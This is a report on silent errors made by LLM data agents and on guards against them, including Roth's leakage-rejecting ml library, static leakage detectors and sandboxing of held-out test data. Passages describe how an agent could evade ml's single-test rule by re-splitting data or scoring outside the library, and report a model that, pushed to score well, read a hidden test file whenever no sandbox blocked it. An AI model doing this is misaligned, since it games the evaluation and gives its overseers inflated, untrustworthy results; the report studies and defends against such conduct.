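# Enforced workflows, statistical guardrails and reviewer agents for automated data analysis

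## Silent errors in automated analysis and the kinds of check against them

A data agent is a language model that analyses data over several steps. It writes code, runs it, reads the results and decides what to do next. Companies and researchers now give such agents whole analyses, from a question in plain English to a finished report. Some of the agents' mistakes stop the program with an error message. Others are silent errors, in which the code runs without an error message and the report reads well, but a number in it is wrong.

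Researchers have proposed many checks against silent errors. Some are guards, which are software rules that stop, change or flag an analysis step regardless of the agent's plan. Others rely on review by a second agent or a person, or on a checklist. Whether a check helps depends on how the error arises and how much of it the check can detect from outside.

### From question to report

Suppose a retailer asks an agent whether a discount raised repeat purchases. The agent lists the files, previews a few rows and infers from the column names which table holds orders and which holds customers. It joins the tables, filters them to a date range, picks a statistical test, runs it and writes up the result. Along the way it makes decisions the retailer never mentioned, such as whether a returned order counts as a purchase and what to do with customers who appear twice.

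The survey *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes automated data analysis as a sequence of steps. At each step the agent takes an action, the data move into a new state, and the agent receives an observation. The last step produces a report, chart or model. Each observation shows only part of the data. After a join, for example, the agent might read five preview rows of a 40,000-row table, and those rows can look normal even if the join has dropped a year of orders.

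Python reports an error when it cannot carry out an instruction, for instance because a column does not exist. It has no information about the question the analysis is meant to answer, so it does not flag an instruction that runs but computes the wrong quantity.

Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, measured how often model-written programs make silent errors, meaning that they run but return a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions from the data of Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, three times under each of four conditions. When the model was given only the question, the dataset's name and the required output format, 71 of 90 programs ran, and 46 of those (64.8%) returned a wrong answer. Adding a card that described the dataset's codes and units reduced silent errors to a third of the programs that ran. Necula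 then allowed the model up to three attempts, showing it the error messages after each failure. All 90 programs ran, but only 69 (76.7%) returned the right answer.

In the last condition the model also had three attempts, but after a failure it received only the original request again, with no hint that anything had gone wrong. It again got 69 of 90 right. The 95% interval for the difference extends about 12 points in one direction and 13 in the other, so error messages may still have a modest effect on correctness. But a program that runs and returns the wrong population figure produces no error message. Necula tested a single model with its extended reasoning switched off. A stronger system would presumably make fewer errors, so the gap is a more durable finding than the error counts.

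Agents that verify their own work also make silent errors. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 runs across three benchmarks in which DS-STAR, an agent with a built-in verification loop, scored zero. In 405 of these runs (69.8%), the agent delivered a wrong result that looked normal and reported no failure. One task required two Top-5 rankings side by side. The agent merged the two lists without specifying which rows belonged together, so the software paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows.

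### The statistical terms

Analysts who build a predictive model usually divide their data into training, validation and test sets. They fit candidate models on the training set, use the validation set repeatedly to choose between them, and use the test set once for a final evaluation. When data are scarce, they often use cross-validation instead. They split the data into, say, five parts (folds), train on four and score on the fifth, repeat until each fold has been used once for scoring, and average the scores. Leakage occurs when analysts build a model using information that they should have reserved for evaluating it or that would be unavailable in real use.

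In hypothesis testing, a p-value is the probability, if there were no effect, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The Type I error rate is the probability of declaring an effect when there is none. Declaring an effect whenever p falls below 0.05 sets this rate at 5%. Power is the probability of detecting a real effect, and it grows with sample size and effect size. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false findings among all reported findings.

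The false discovery rate (FDR) can be far higher than the Type I error rate. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with a power of 80% and a threshold of 0.05. On average it reports 80 real effects and, from the 900 false hypotheses, 45 spurious ones. So 36% of its findings are false, although every test was valid.

### How pure noise comes to look predictive

A standard textbook simulation demonstrates leakage. It has 50 samples, half in each of two classes, and each sample has 5,000 random measurements unrelated to its class, so the true error rate of any classifier is 50%. The analyst first picks the 100 measurements that correlate most strongly with the class across all 50 samples. The analyst then uses cross-validation to estimate the error of a classifier that assigns each sample the class of its nearest neighbour on those 100 measurements. The estimated error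 averages 3% over 50 repetitions of the simulation.

The error is in the first step, where the analyst selects measurements using every sample, including those that cross-validation later holds out. With 50 samples, the correlation between a random measurement and the class varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√49, or 0.14. Among 5,000 such measurements, the top 100 will have correlations of roughly 0.3 or more by chance. In a random ten of the 50 samples, these 100 measurements still correlate with the class at about 0.28 on average, although the true correlation is zero. The classifier therefore appears to predict samples that played no part in building it.

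The cure is to repeat the selection inside the cross-validation. For each fold, the analyst picks the best 100 measurements from the other folds only, fits the classifier there and scores it on the fold left out. The correlations in the held-out samples then average about zero, and the false advantage disappears. Both versions contain the same operations in a different order, and both run without a warning. (Textbooks tend to allow screening on all the data if it ignores the class, for example keeping the measurements that vary most. Later statistical work has shown that even this can bias the estimate.)

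Leakage is common in published research. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University keep a running list of papers that report leakage errors in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. As of its last update in May 2024, the list had 41 papers from 30 fields, which together found errors in 648 studies. There seems to be no later count, since Roth (2026) still used this figure in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*.

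The number covers only the places where somebody looked, so it does not estimate how often leakage occurs. The reviews on the list found errors in 156 of 171 legal studies, but in 18 of 122 studies in one area of neuroimaging. Some types of leakage also inflate results much more than others, and the effect can be large enough to undermine a paper's main claim. Four papers in political science reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage and found that the complex models did not perform substantively better. They add that nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. All of this work predates the widespread use of data agents, but agents learn to write analysis code from examples that people wrote, so they may make the same errors.

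### Errors of procedure and errors of judgment

Selecting features using all the data, including the test data, is a procedural error. It is wrong whatever the study is about, and a program can detect it from a record of which rows each step used. Whether a choice is an error of judgment depends on what someone wanted to find out. For example, an agent studying a hospital programme might do every calculation correctly but use length of stay as the outcome when the doctors care about readmission.

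*Grading the Grader* (2026), a study of how to evaluate an agentic data analysis system, describes a case that requires judgment. The question was whether higher-quality blades pass inspection at least 3% more often. The agent's first program crashed, so the agent rewrote the code, kept the same one-sided test and reported a p-value of 0.006. A component that inspects the agent's work was required only to confirm that the code ran without error, and it did so. The reference answer used a different specification of the test. A two-sided test on the same statistic would give 0.012, and choosing between the one-sided and two-sided tests requires deciding what the question means.

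The same divide appears in the results of RADAR, a system by Yan and colleagues that inspects each operation an agent submits. Across 1,054 tasks, RADAR produced 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for DS-STAR. Among delivered answers, wrong transformations of the data fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, while wrong choices of scope or selection, such as the wrong source or subset, fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. RADAR also changes how the agent explores files, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the checks. Still, the pattern is what one would expect, because a program can count the rows that come out of a join but cannot tell from that count whether the retailer wanted returned orders included.

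Some leakage also takes judgment to detect. Roth, whose software rejects several kinds of leakage, acknowledges that it cannot detect a feature that encodes the outcome under a different name. A column called "discharge code" looks ordinary unless someone knows that the hospital fills it in after the patient has died.

A question of judgment can become one of procedure if a person writes down the outcome, the denominator and the test before the analysis starts. A program can then compare the agent's choices with that record, although someone still has to get the record right. Necula recommends validating analyses against a frozen specification of this kind.

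### The workflow harness

Most checks are built into the harness, the fixed program around an agent that decides which data, tools and steps it gets. Zhou and colleagues use the term "workflow harness" somewhat more broadly, to mean the control structure that governs how an agent builds, monitors and revises its workflow, the path it actually takes through a task. This harness has five functions: perception (working out what the data contain), planning, execution, verification and repair. The agent invokes them as needed and may return to an earlier one. This flexibility can weaken protection, because the agent may skip a verification step that a fixed program would run every time.

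The survey gives four reasons why silent failures persist even when each component works as designed. One is that agents don't pass on their uncertainty. An agent may be only fairly confident that a column called "rev" means revenue, but the query it writes doesn't record that doubt, and every later step treats the guess as fact. Another is that agents seldom ask for clarification. A request about "growth" or "regional performance" has several reasonable readings, and an agent tends to pick the most likely one because it has no sound rule for when to assume and when to ask the user.

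The remaining two reasons concern learning from past mistakes. Agents reuse earlier repairs when problems look similar on the surface, so a fix that suited one dataset can do harm on another. The field also has no large shared collection of failed analyses with their symptoms and remedies, so each team tests its checks on a small set of its own. These reasons are the surveyors' diagnoses, and they did not measure how many silent errors each problem causes. But discarded uncertainty and unasked questions look like the main sources of errors of judgment, where a software rule has the least information to check.

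### Four strengths of intervention

Advice is the weakest intervention. A prompt can tell the agent never to select features on test data, and a checklist can include the same rule for a human author. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist of 32 questions for researchers who use machine learning. Advice is easy to give and can cover matters of judgment that no program could settle, but it works only if the reader follows it. Roth concludes that enforcement is missing, because the knowledge needed to avoid the most common kinds of leakage is more than a decade old.

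Detection means looking for errors after they have been made. A program scans the finished code for known patterns of leakage, or a reviewer agent (a separate model instance) reads the record of the analysis. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* that an automated auditor did much better with logs and code than with the finished paper alone. Detection does not restrict how the agent works, but someone has to act on the warning, and by then later steps may depend on the mistake.

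A stricter harness rejects an invalid step as the agent attempts it. RADAR would have refused to merge the two Top-5 lists and asked the agent either to state how the rows should pair up or to confirm that it wanted all 25 combinations. How strongly RADAR responds depends on how clear the evidence of an error is. If the agent has already listed every value in a column and the only ones are "USA" and "Canada", RADAR refuses a filter for "United States". If the agent has seen only a partial preview, RADAR allows the filter, because the missing value might be further down. When a join returns no rows, RADAR only gives advice, since an empty result can be correct.

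The strongest intervention makes the error impossible. If the test answers are on a server that the agent cannot read and that scores only one set of predictions, the agent cannot tune its model against those answers, however it writes its code. This restriction does not require a list of forbidden code patterns, but it also prevents legitimate uses of the data. For example, an agent that never sees the test set will not notice if half of its labels are corrupt.

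### Misses and false alarms

A check can fail in two ways. A miss occurs when it passes an analysis that contains the error it was meant to catch, and a false alarm when it stops or flags a valid one. Take an invented set of 100 analyses, 20 of which contain some error:

| | Contains the error | Valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check flags it | 16 | 12 (false alarms) | 28 |
| Check passes it | 4 (misses) | 68 | 72 |
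| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A developer could truthfully report that this check catches 80% of errors, but it also flags 15% of valid analyses, and 12 of its 28 flags are wrong. Neither rate means much alone, because a check that flagged every analysis would catch every error and one that flagged none would never raise a false alarm. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because the check is right in 84 of 100 cases and flagging nothing would be right in 80.

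How likely a flag is to be correct also depends on how common the error is. If only 2 of the 100 analyses contained it, the same check would on average catch 1.6 of them and raise nearly 15 false alarms, so about one flag in ten would be correct. These false alarms take some time to read if the check is advisory, but if it rejects steps outright, they block valid work or push the agent to change a correct analysis.

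*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) had agents build simulation models of factories. Thirty attempts failed without running into a limit, all of them through silent errors. A gate that required each model to build and run caught none of them. Checks on the models' behaviour flagged 16 (53%), but 15 of those had the same mistake. The agent had stopped two machines for the operator's break without stopping the operator, whom the simulation then counted as busy. A single rule, that no resource may be busy while its station is stopped, caught all 15 without a false alarm. The checks caught only one of the other 15 errors.

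Most of the false alarms came from a check based on Little's law, which states that the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate times the average time each spends there. The law holds over long periods, but the check ran for a short one, and it flagged correct models on a task with a large incoming queue.

Automated scoring of agents can also produce false alarms. In a first run of the Eurostat benchmark, Necula did not tell the model how to label ranking entries or whether to give units as codes or words. The scoring program so marked answers with the right figures as wrong, and it understated the share of correct answers by 23.4 percentage points in the condition with error messages.

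## Library guards that reject data leakage

Data agents build most of their analyses from ready-made functions, such as those in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. These functions are a good place for a guard because an agent rarely trains a model without them. A training function could check where its data came from and stop with an error if the data included test rows. This would work better for leakage than for most silent errors, because much leakage comes from mistakes in procedure.

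Roth has built a library, ml, on this principle, with versions for Python and R. It covers supervised learning on tables, in which a model learns to predict one column from the others. Roth calls the design a grammar, meaning a small set of operations with rules about how they may follow one another. The rules are standard textbook advice, but ml raises an error when an analyst breaks one, whereas scikit-learn still returns a number.

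### Eight operations and a register of fingerprints

A workflow in ml starts with `split`, which divides a table into training, validation and test parts. It also provides the training and validation parts combined as a development part, so the analyst can fit the final model on as much data as possible.

| Operation | What it does | Which data it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| `split` | Divides a table into parts | Any table |
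| `cv` | Sets up the folds for cross-validation | Training or development part |
| `prepare` | Scales columns, encodes categories, fills gaps | Training, validation or development part |
| `fit` | Trains a model | The same parts, or the output of `cv` or `prepare` |
| `evaluate` | Scores a model, as often as the analyst likes | Any part except the test part |
| `assess` | Scores a model for the final judgment | The test part, once |
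| `predict` | Applies a model to rows of data | Any table |
| `explain` | Shows which columns the model relies on | Any table |

When `split` runs, it computes a fingerprint of each part, a short code derived from the part's contents, and records it in a register with a tag for the part's role. When `fit` later receives a table, it looks up the table's fingerprint. It stops before training begins if the fingerprint has no entry, which means the table did not come from `split`, or if the entry has the test tag. Earlier versions of the library attached the tag to the table itself, and ordinary table operations could remove it without warning. The register avoids this problem because the fingerprint depends only on the table's contents.

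Roth condenses the rules into four hard constraints:

1. The test part allows one assessment, whichever model the analyst wants to assess.
2. Preparation comes after the split, and in cross-validation `fit` repeats it within each fold.
3. Each operation accepts only suitable inputs. For example, `evaluate` needs a trained model, and `fit` rejects the test part.
4. `fit` rejects any table that is not in the register.

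The main novelty is the separation of `evaluate` from `assess`. Roth bases it on Michael Scriven's 1967 distinction between formative evaluation, which helps to improve something, and summative evaluation, which judges the finished product. An analyst may call `evaluate` hundreds of times on the validation part and adjust the model after each score. `assess` returns a different type, Evidence, which no other operation accepts as input. Other libraries use terms that obscure this distinction. For example, scikit-learn's cross-validation reports a "test score" for each fold, although analysts routinely use those scores to choose between models.

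### The same mistake in two libraries

Suppose an agent has to predict which customers will leave a company. In this scikit-learn code it trains two models, scores both on the test set and reports the better score:

```python
X_fit, X_test, y_fit, y_test = train_test_split(X, y, random_state=7)

results = {}
for learner in (LogisticRegression(), RandomForestClassifier()):
    learner.fit(X_fit, y_fit)
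    chance = learner.predict_proba(X_test)[:, 1]
    results[type(learner).__name__] = roc_auc_score(y_test, chance)

winner = max(results, key=results.get)
print(winner, results[winner])
```

The code runs without a warning, but it uses the test set to help choose the model. The chosen model's score is therefore partly due to luck with these particular rows and is too high on average. scikit-learn can't detect this because nothing in `X_test` marks it as test data.

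A direct translation into ml looks like this:

```python
parts = ml.split(customers, target="left", seed=7)

for name in ("logistic", "rf"):
    model = ml.fit(parts.train, "left", algorithm=name, seed=7)
    print(name, ml.assess(model, test=parts.test))
```

On the first pass through the loop, `fit` finds the training part in the register and trains a logistic regression. `assess` checks that the test part has the right tag and no earlier assessment, then returns a score and marks the part as assessed. On the second pass, `fit` trains a random forest, but `assess` finds the mark and raises a `PartitionError`. Changing the model makes no difference because the mark belongs to the test part. If the agent had called `evaluate` on the test part, the loop would have failed on its first pass.

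The valid version chooses on the validation part and touches the test part once:

```python
for name in ("logistic", "rf"):
    model = ml.fit(parts.train, "left", algorithm=name, seed=7)
    print(name, ml.evaluate(model, parts.valid))

final = ml.fit(parts.dev, "left", algorithm="rf", seed=7)
print(ml.assess(final, test=parts.test))
```

An agent that makes this correction in the same session will still get an error on the last line, because its first attempt used up the test part. To finish, it would have to split the data again with another seed, which produces a test part with a new fingerprint. An agent could also use this method to evade the rule altogether.

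### What other libraries enforce and what they encourage

Several established libraries already prevent one kind of leakage. In scikit-learn, an analyst can put a scaling step and a model into a Pipeline. During cross-validation the Pipeline then learns the scaling from the training rows of each fold and applies it to the held-out rows. An analyst who scales the whole table by hand beforehand gets no such protection. tidymodels, a family of packages for R, works in a similar way with "recipes" of preparation steps inside a "workflow", as does mlr3, another R framework, with building blocks called PipeOps. Roth compares the four libraries as follows:

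| Library | Preparation within each fold | One final test |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | Enforced inside a Pipeline | Left to the analyst |
| tidymodels | Enforced for recipes inside a workflow | Encouraged by the function `last_fit` |
| mlr3 | Enforced inside PipeOps | Left to the analyst |
| ml | Default | Enforced within a session |

The function `last_fit` makes the correct procedure convenient by training the chosen model and scoring it on the test set in one step. It does not stop an analyst who dislikes the result from changing the model and testing again. mlr3 checks the types of inputs and outputs more formally than the other libraries, but these checks only establish that the steps of a pipeline are compatible, so a pipeline can pass them and still leak data.

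Roth wrote both ml and this comparison, and acknowledges that the older libraries are far more mature and cover much more ground. Roth also knows of no other framework in the peer-reviewed literature that rejects a second final test at the moment of the call. (The reusable holdout, a mechanism from 2015, acts at the same moment but permits a limited number of further looks.)

### How much each kind of leakage inflates a score

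The value of these guards depends on how much damage they prevent. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the damage from leakage on 2,047 datasets, most of them from the public repository OpenML. Each dataset is for a yes-or-no prediction problem, and the median one has about 1,900 rows and 18 columns. For every dataset, Roth ran a clean workflow and a leaky one that differed only in a single deliberate error, using the same five cross-validation folds and random seed for both.

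The outcome was the difference in AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An inflation of 0.040 means that the model appears to rank four more of every 100 such pairs correctly than it really does.

Normalising a column means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. When Roth computed these two numbers from all the rows, including the test rows, the average AUC changed by 0.000 for both logistic regression and random forests. This is because adding the test fold to the calculation typically moves the mean by only about 1% of a standard deviation in a dataset with 1,900 rows. The calculation also never uses the outcome column, so it leaks no information about which test rows are positive.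 In eight related experiments, including one that removed outliers before the split, inflation was below 0.005. A chain of three such errors lowered the AUC by 0.007.

Repeatedly using the test data to choose a model had a much larger effect. Roth set up 19 model configurations, drew some of them at random and kept the one with the best test score. With ten configurations drawn, the reported AUC was on average 0.040 higher than in the clean workflow, and higher in 92% of the datasets. With five the average difference was 0.022, and with two it was about zero.

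However, some of the 0.040 is a true improvement that a proper choice on validation data would also have found. The clean workflow picked one of the 19 configurations at random, which a sensible analyst would not do. The configurations included single decision trees and random forests, and a forest is often the better model.

Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the effect at the median dataset size. The estimate relies on a separate experiment in which Roth trained the same model with ten random seeds and reported the best score. Since the seeds differ only by chance, Roth treats the inflation of 0.045 as pure luck. But in another experiment in the same study, on nearly the same datasets, picking the best of ten seeds added only 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression. Based on the random forest figure, luck would explain about 40% of the 0.040 effect.

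The effect of repeated looks was also about as strong in datasets with more than 5,000 rows as in those with fewer than 500. The effect of luck should shrink as the test set grows, so this too suggests that real differences between models account for more of the effect than Roth's 90% implies.

With only one configuration available, both workflows pick at random and should tie. Instead, the leaky workflow scored 0.021 lower and came out ahead in only 20% of the datasets. Roth suggests noise as the cause, but noise would largely cancel out over 2,047 datasets, so the two workflows must differ in some other way as well.

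Choosing on test data is still bad practice. The ranking of the errors also seems reliable, because repeated looks at the test set would do more harm than normalisation even if luck made up well under half of the effect. The exact figure is less certain, and a safer estimate is that ten looks inflate the AUC by about 0.02 to 0.04 on a dataset of ordinary size.

### Feature selection before the split

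The leakage example in the previous section, in which pure noise appeared to predict a class, involved feature selection but no repeated looks. Roth lists "feature selection using test labels" as the target of the fourth constraint in the table that justifies the four constraints, and gives its effect as 0.040, but that figure is the result for repeated looks. Roth measured feature selection separately in a companion study and found a smaller effect.

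On 72 datasets with fewer columns than rows, selecting features before the split raised the AUC by 0.001 on average. On 49 datasets with more than one column for every ten rows, it raised the AUC by 0.018 on average and by about 0.10 in the worst cases. The 0.040 figure therefore overstates the average harm of this error in both groups, but is well below the harm in the worst cases.

Brain imaging data have a great many columns, which matters for the same reason as in the noise simulation. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) predicted three characteristics of young people from the strength of the connections between their brain regions. They used four datasets of about 400 to 8,000 participants each and measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual values.

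In one dataset of a few hundred participants, the correct procedure predicted age very well (a correlation of 0.80), reasoning test scores moderately (0.30) and attention problems not at all (0.01). Using all participants to select the connections before splitting the data raised the correlation by 0.03 for age and 0.17 for reasoning. For attention problems, it rose from 0.01 to 0.48, so a researcher would have reported a respectable finding where there was none.

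Across all four datasets the inflation ranged from 0.03 to 0.52, and it was smallest in the largest dataset. These are correlations, so they can't be compared directly with Roth's differences in AUC, but the two studies show the same pattern. Leaky feature selection has little effect where there are many rows or a strong real signal, and it can produce a false result where there are few rows and no signal. An average over thousands of ordinary tables hides the latter cases, where the error does the most harm.

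The leak also changed what the models appeared to show about the brain. Rosenblatt and colleagues compared the weight each model gave to each connection. The correlation between the leaky and correct models' weights was between 0.39 and 0.72, lower than for any other leak they tried. So even where the leak barely changes the score, researchers who interpret the selected features may draw the wrong conclusions.

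### What this means for "split before preprocessing"

Courses and tutorials commonly teach the avoidance of leakage as a single rule, which is to split the data before any preprocessing. "Preprocessing" covers steps that differ enormously in how much they leak. Roth's measurements include the following:

| Step carried out before the split | Uses the outcome column? | Average change in AUC | Datasets |
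|---|---|---|---|
| Normalising columns | No | 0.000 | 2,047 |
| Combining columns by principal component analysis | No | +0.001 | 1,930 |
| Selecting features, fewer columns than rows | Yes | +0.001 | 72 |
| Selecting features, over one column per ten rows | Yes | +0.018 | 49 |
| Target encoding | Yes | +0.021 | 1,208 |
| Oversampling, with 2,000 rows | Yes | +0.069 | 206 |

Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the rows in that category. If those rows include test rows, the averages partly reveal the test outcomes to the model. Oversampling balances the data by adding copies of rows from the rarer class. If it happens before the split, some rows end up in both the training and the test set, and a flexible model can memorize them. With only 50 rows, oversampling before the split inflated measured performance by 0.247.

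Leakage does serious damage when a step uses the outcome or duplicates rows. Normalisation, the usual textbook example, does neither. This matters when writing instructions for a data agent or judging its work. An agent can follow the rule to split first and fit its scaler on the training rows, then try twenty models on the test set. A reviewer who checks only the scaler would pass that analysis and reject a harmless one that normalised before splitting.

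The rule is still worth following, since a scikit-learn Pipeline makes it almost effortless and it covers the damaging steps. Roth keeps it as the second constraint for the same reason. The rule would be better if the instructions also singled out any step that uses the outcome and allowed one use of the test set.

Normalisation may not be harmless everywhere either. Roth's datasets are mostly tidy academic tables with independent rows, and Roth advises against relaxing the rule for clinical or time-ordered data without a separate check. Leakage can also make a result look worse. Brain imaging researchers often remove the influence of factors such as sex or head movement before fitting a model. When Rosenblatt and colleagues did this on all participants at once, the correlations fell by up to 0.09. A search for suspiciously good results would miss this error.

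A random split can itself cause leakage if the rows follow a time order, because the model can train on rows that come later than the ones it is tested on. Roth found 14 datasets with real timestamps, and on these a random split raised the AUC by 0.023 on average. But the AUC rose in only eight of the 14, so the average depends on a few datasets, such as one on credit card fraud. The ml library has versions of `split` for time-ordered and grouped data, though the analyst has to know when to use them, because the library accepts a random split of a time series without a warning.

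### Detectors that read finished code

ml can only check calls to its own functions, and most analysis code uses other libraries. A static detector takes the opposite approach. It reads a finished program without running it and looks for leakage in whatever functions the program calls.

*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector that traces how each table in a program derives from earlier ones. It labels each step by whether the step treats rows separately or combines them. Filling empty cells with a fixed value treats each row separately, so it cannot leak. Computing a column's mean combines rows, so anything that later depends on that mean contains information from all of them. The detector reports a leak if a step that combines rows connects the test data to the training data. It also reports programs that train on test rows, or that repeatedly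 score models on the same test data without another test set in reserve.

Yang and colleagues found that the detector was right in 92.9% of cases and took a few seconds for most notebooks (documents that mix code, results and text). They then ran it on more than 100,000 public notebooks and found leakage in nearly 30% of them. This figure measures how often the patterns occur, not how many results were badly wrong. The detector counts early normalisation as leakage, but Yang and colleagues note that leaks in preprocessing often have little effect.

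Roth describes two further tools. *Abstract Interpretation for Data Leakage Detection in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban, 2024) presents one that tracks labels such as "train" and "test" through a notebook and flags any test data that reach a training function. On 2,111 notebooks from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, 93% of the flags were correct. The other, LeakageDetector 2.0 (Truong and colleagues, 2025), builds on the method of Yang and colleagues. It runs in Jupyter, the most common notebook software, and uses a language model to suggest corrections.

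The 93% is the share of flags that were right, so it doesn't count the leaks that the tool missed. The 92.9% is the share of all verdicts that were right, including the easy ones on clean code.

For a data agent, the harness could run a static detector on each program before accepting the result. This would catch feature selection done with scikit-learn before the data are split, which ml can miss. But Yang and colleagues had to label the functions of three popular Python libraries by hand, and the detector has no labels for functions from elsewhere. They also left out errors that depend on what the data mean, such as a column that reveals the outcome or a random split of a time series.

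A much cruder detector than these can still be useful if someone has time to read its output. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models build AI agents for businesses. To make sure the models could not see the hidden test cases, they wrote a scanner that searched everything visible to a model for telltale strings, and they deliberately set it to flag too much. This is a different kind of leakage from errors in splitting data or training a model, which the scanner did not examine.

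The scanner produced 348 hits across seven tasks. People read each one in context and found no real leak. Some false alarms came from the phrase "ground truth", which the models used for test cases they had invented. The result is some evidence that the benchmark's isolation measures worked, but it does not show whether the scanner would have caught a real leak.

### What gets past the guards

According to Roth, ml's guarantee against data leakage holds for a workflow that uses only the eight operations, runs in a single session and splits the data once, with no columns derived from the outcome beforehand. Outside those conditions, data can still leak in several ways.

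The register lasts only as long as the session, so after a restart the guards treat the test part as unused. This is a bigger weakness for agents than for people, because many harnesses run each piece of an agent's code in a new process. Roth proposes an outer layer that would keep the register between sessions but leaves it to future work. Splitting the data again has the same effect as a restart, because the register identifies tables by their contents and doesn't record that two test parts came from the same data. Tables with certain unusual column types get no fingerprint, and the guards let them through without warning. The library also has a setting that switches off all the guards.

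The largest gap is that the guards don't cover code outside the library. `predict` accepts any table at any time, including the test part. An agent could generate predictions for the test rows with ten different models, score them with scikit-learn and call `assess` only after choosing the best. According to its written rules, ml would not block this.

The same gap affects feature selection. ml rejects a table of selected features if the agent passes it straight to `fit`, but `split` accepts any table. If the agent selects features with other software and then splits the result, `split` registers the new parts and `fit` accepts them, even though Roth lists "select features, then split, then fit" among the workflows that ml rejects. Roth acknowledges this in the list of known gaps, which says that ml doesn't detect columns derived from the outcome before the split. The noise simulation from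 the previous section would therefore pass with its false accuracy intact if the agent selected the features before calling ml.

The register also does not protect against a column that gives away the outcome, such as the hospital's discharge code. Questionnaire data may be another example in studies that classify autism. According to *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, recent models that use brain scans reach AUCs between 0.70 and 0.80, while studies that add questionnaire data report accuracies of 95 to 100%. Clinicians diagnose autism by observing behaviour, so a questionnaire about behaviour may come close to restating the diagnosis.

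Repeated use can also make the validation part less reliable. If an agent compares 500 configurations with `evaluate`, it will tend to pick one that scored well on the validation rows partly by chance. ml counts these calls and shows the total but never blocks one. The single `assess` call at the end still gives an unbiased score for the chosen model, though it may be lower than the validation score.

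A score computed without leakage can still come with a misleading margin of error. Roth computed the usual 95% intervals from cross-validation and compared them with each model's score on a large held-out half of the data. The intervals contained that score only 55% of the time. The usual formula treats the five folds as independent, although they share most of their training rows. A wider interval, which uses the spread between folds without dividing it by the square root of the number of folds, contained the score about 87% of the time. ml does not check how an analyst reports uncertainty, so it would not catch this error either.

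The largest open question is whether the library reduces errors in practice. Roth acknowledges that the paper, dated May 2026, reports no trial of this, and proposes one in which students would write an analysis with either ml or scikit-learn. An automatic checker, blinded to the library used, would count the leaks. With 25 students in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a large difference. Roth writes that the design would be "correct but practically inert" if there were no such difference.

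Roth also predicts that the guards will work equally well on code from language models. This needs a separate trial, because a student who gets a `PartitionError` may stop and read why, while an agent told to produce a score may simply split the data again. A trial that counted only the errors raised by ml would record the agent's workaround as a success.

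## Keeping held-out data out of the agent's reach

Removing the test data from the environment where the agent's code runs is a stronger measure than ml's guards, because the code then can't use the data, whichever library it calls.

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes a harness built on this idea for AI systems that propose and test scientific hypotheses. In the main example, an agent tries to improve a classifier, and each hypothesis is a possible improvement, such as rescaling the columns.

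### A test the agent cannot replace

A controlling program generates the harness before the language model writes any code. The model then fills in a few functions, including one that optimises a classifier and one that supplies the baseline for comparison. Each hypothesis goes through the following steps:

1. The harness loads the exploration data, which the agent may use freely, and passes a copy to the optimisation function.
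2. The function returns a finished model, which the harness freezes.
3. The harness loads the held-out rows reserved for this hypothesis.
4. It computes the errors of the new model and the baseline on every row.
5. It runs a fixed statistical test on the differences and passes the p-value to an error budget, which decides whether the result counts as a discovery.

The harness runs a paired permutation test. If the new model were no better than the baseline, each row's difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The harness therefore randomly flips the signs of the differences many times. The p-value is the share of these trials in which the new model's advantage is at least as large as the observed one.

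Locking the statistical test into the harness helps only if the test is valid. Sargsyan's original harness used a t-test on cross-validation scores, which treats overlapping folds as independent. In simulations with no real improvement, the t-test had a false positive rate of 37% instead of the nominal 5%. The permutation test had a rate of 4.9%.

The agent still supplies the baseline, and almost any model will beat a weak enough one. Sargsyan acknowledges that the harness does not detect a weak baseline. A person could prevent this problem by choosing the baseline before the agent starts.

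### A function's inputs and a process's files

Passing only exploration data to the optimisation function does not stop its code from opening other files. The code runs in an ordinary Python process with the same disk access as any other program the user runs, so it can read the held-out file with one line that contains the file's path.

Sargsyan closes this gap with a Linux feature called a mount namespace, which gives a process its own view of the file system. In that view, the data folder contains only the exploration file. Any program that the code starts has the same view, so it can't open the held-out file even with the correct path. The held-out file is available only in the later step that tests the frozen model.

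To test this sandbox, Sargsyan had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 programs under each of four conditions. The instructions were either ordinary or pushed the model to score well with any data it could find, and the dataset was either private or public. Each program ran once with the held-out file in place and once in the sandbox. Every working program written under pressure read the file when it ran outside the sandbox, but none did inside it. Programs written under ordinary instructions never tried to read the file, although the instructions included its location.

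The 100% rate shows that limiting a function's inputs does not stop code written to get around the limit. It does not estimate how often agents cheat unprompted. The ordinary programs are more informative about that, and zero attempts in 100 programs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The model also wrote each program in one go, without seeing a score, so an agent that works for hours and keeps getting disappointing results might behave differently.

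Sargsyan tested the sandbox as a separate component, and the running system does not use it yet. The published case studies therefore relied only on limiting the function's inputs.

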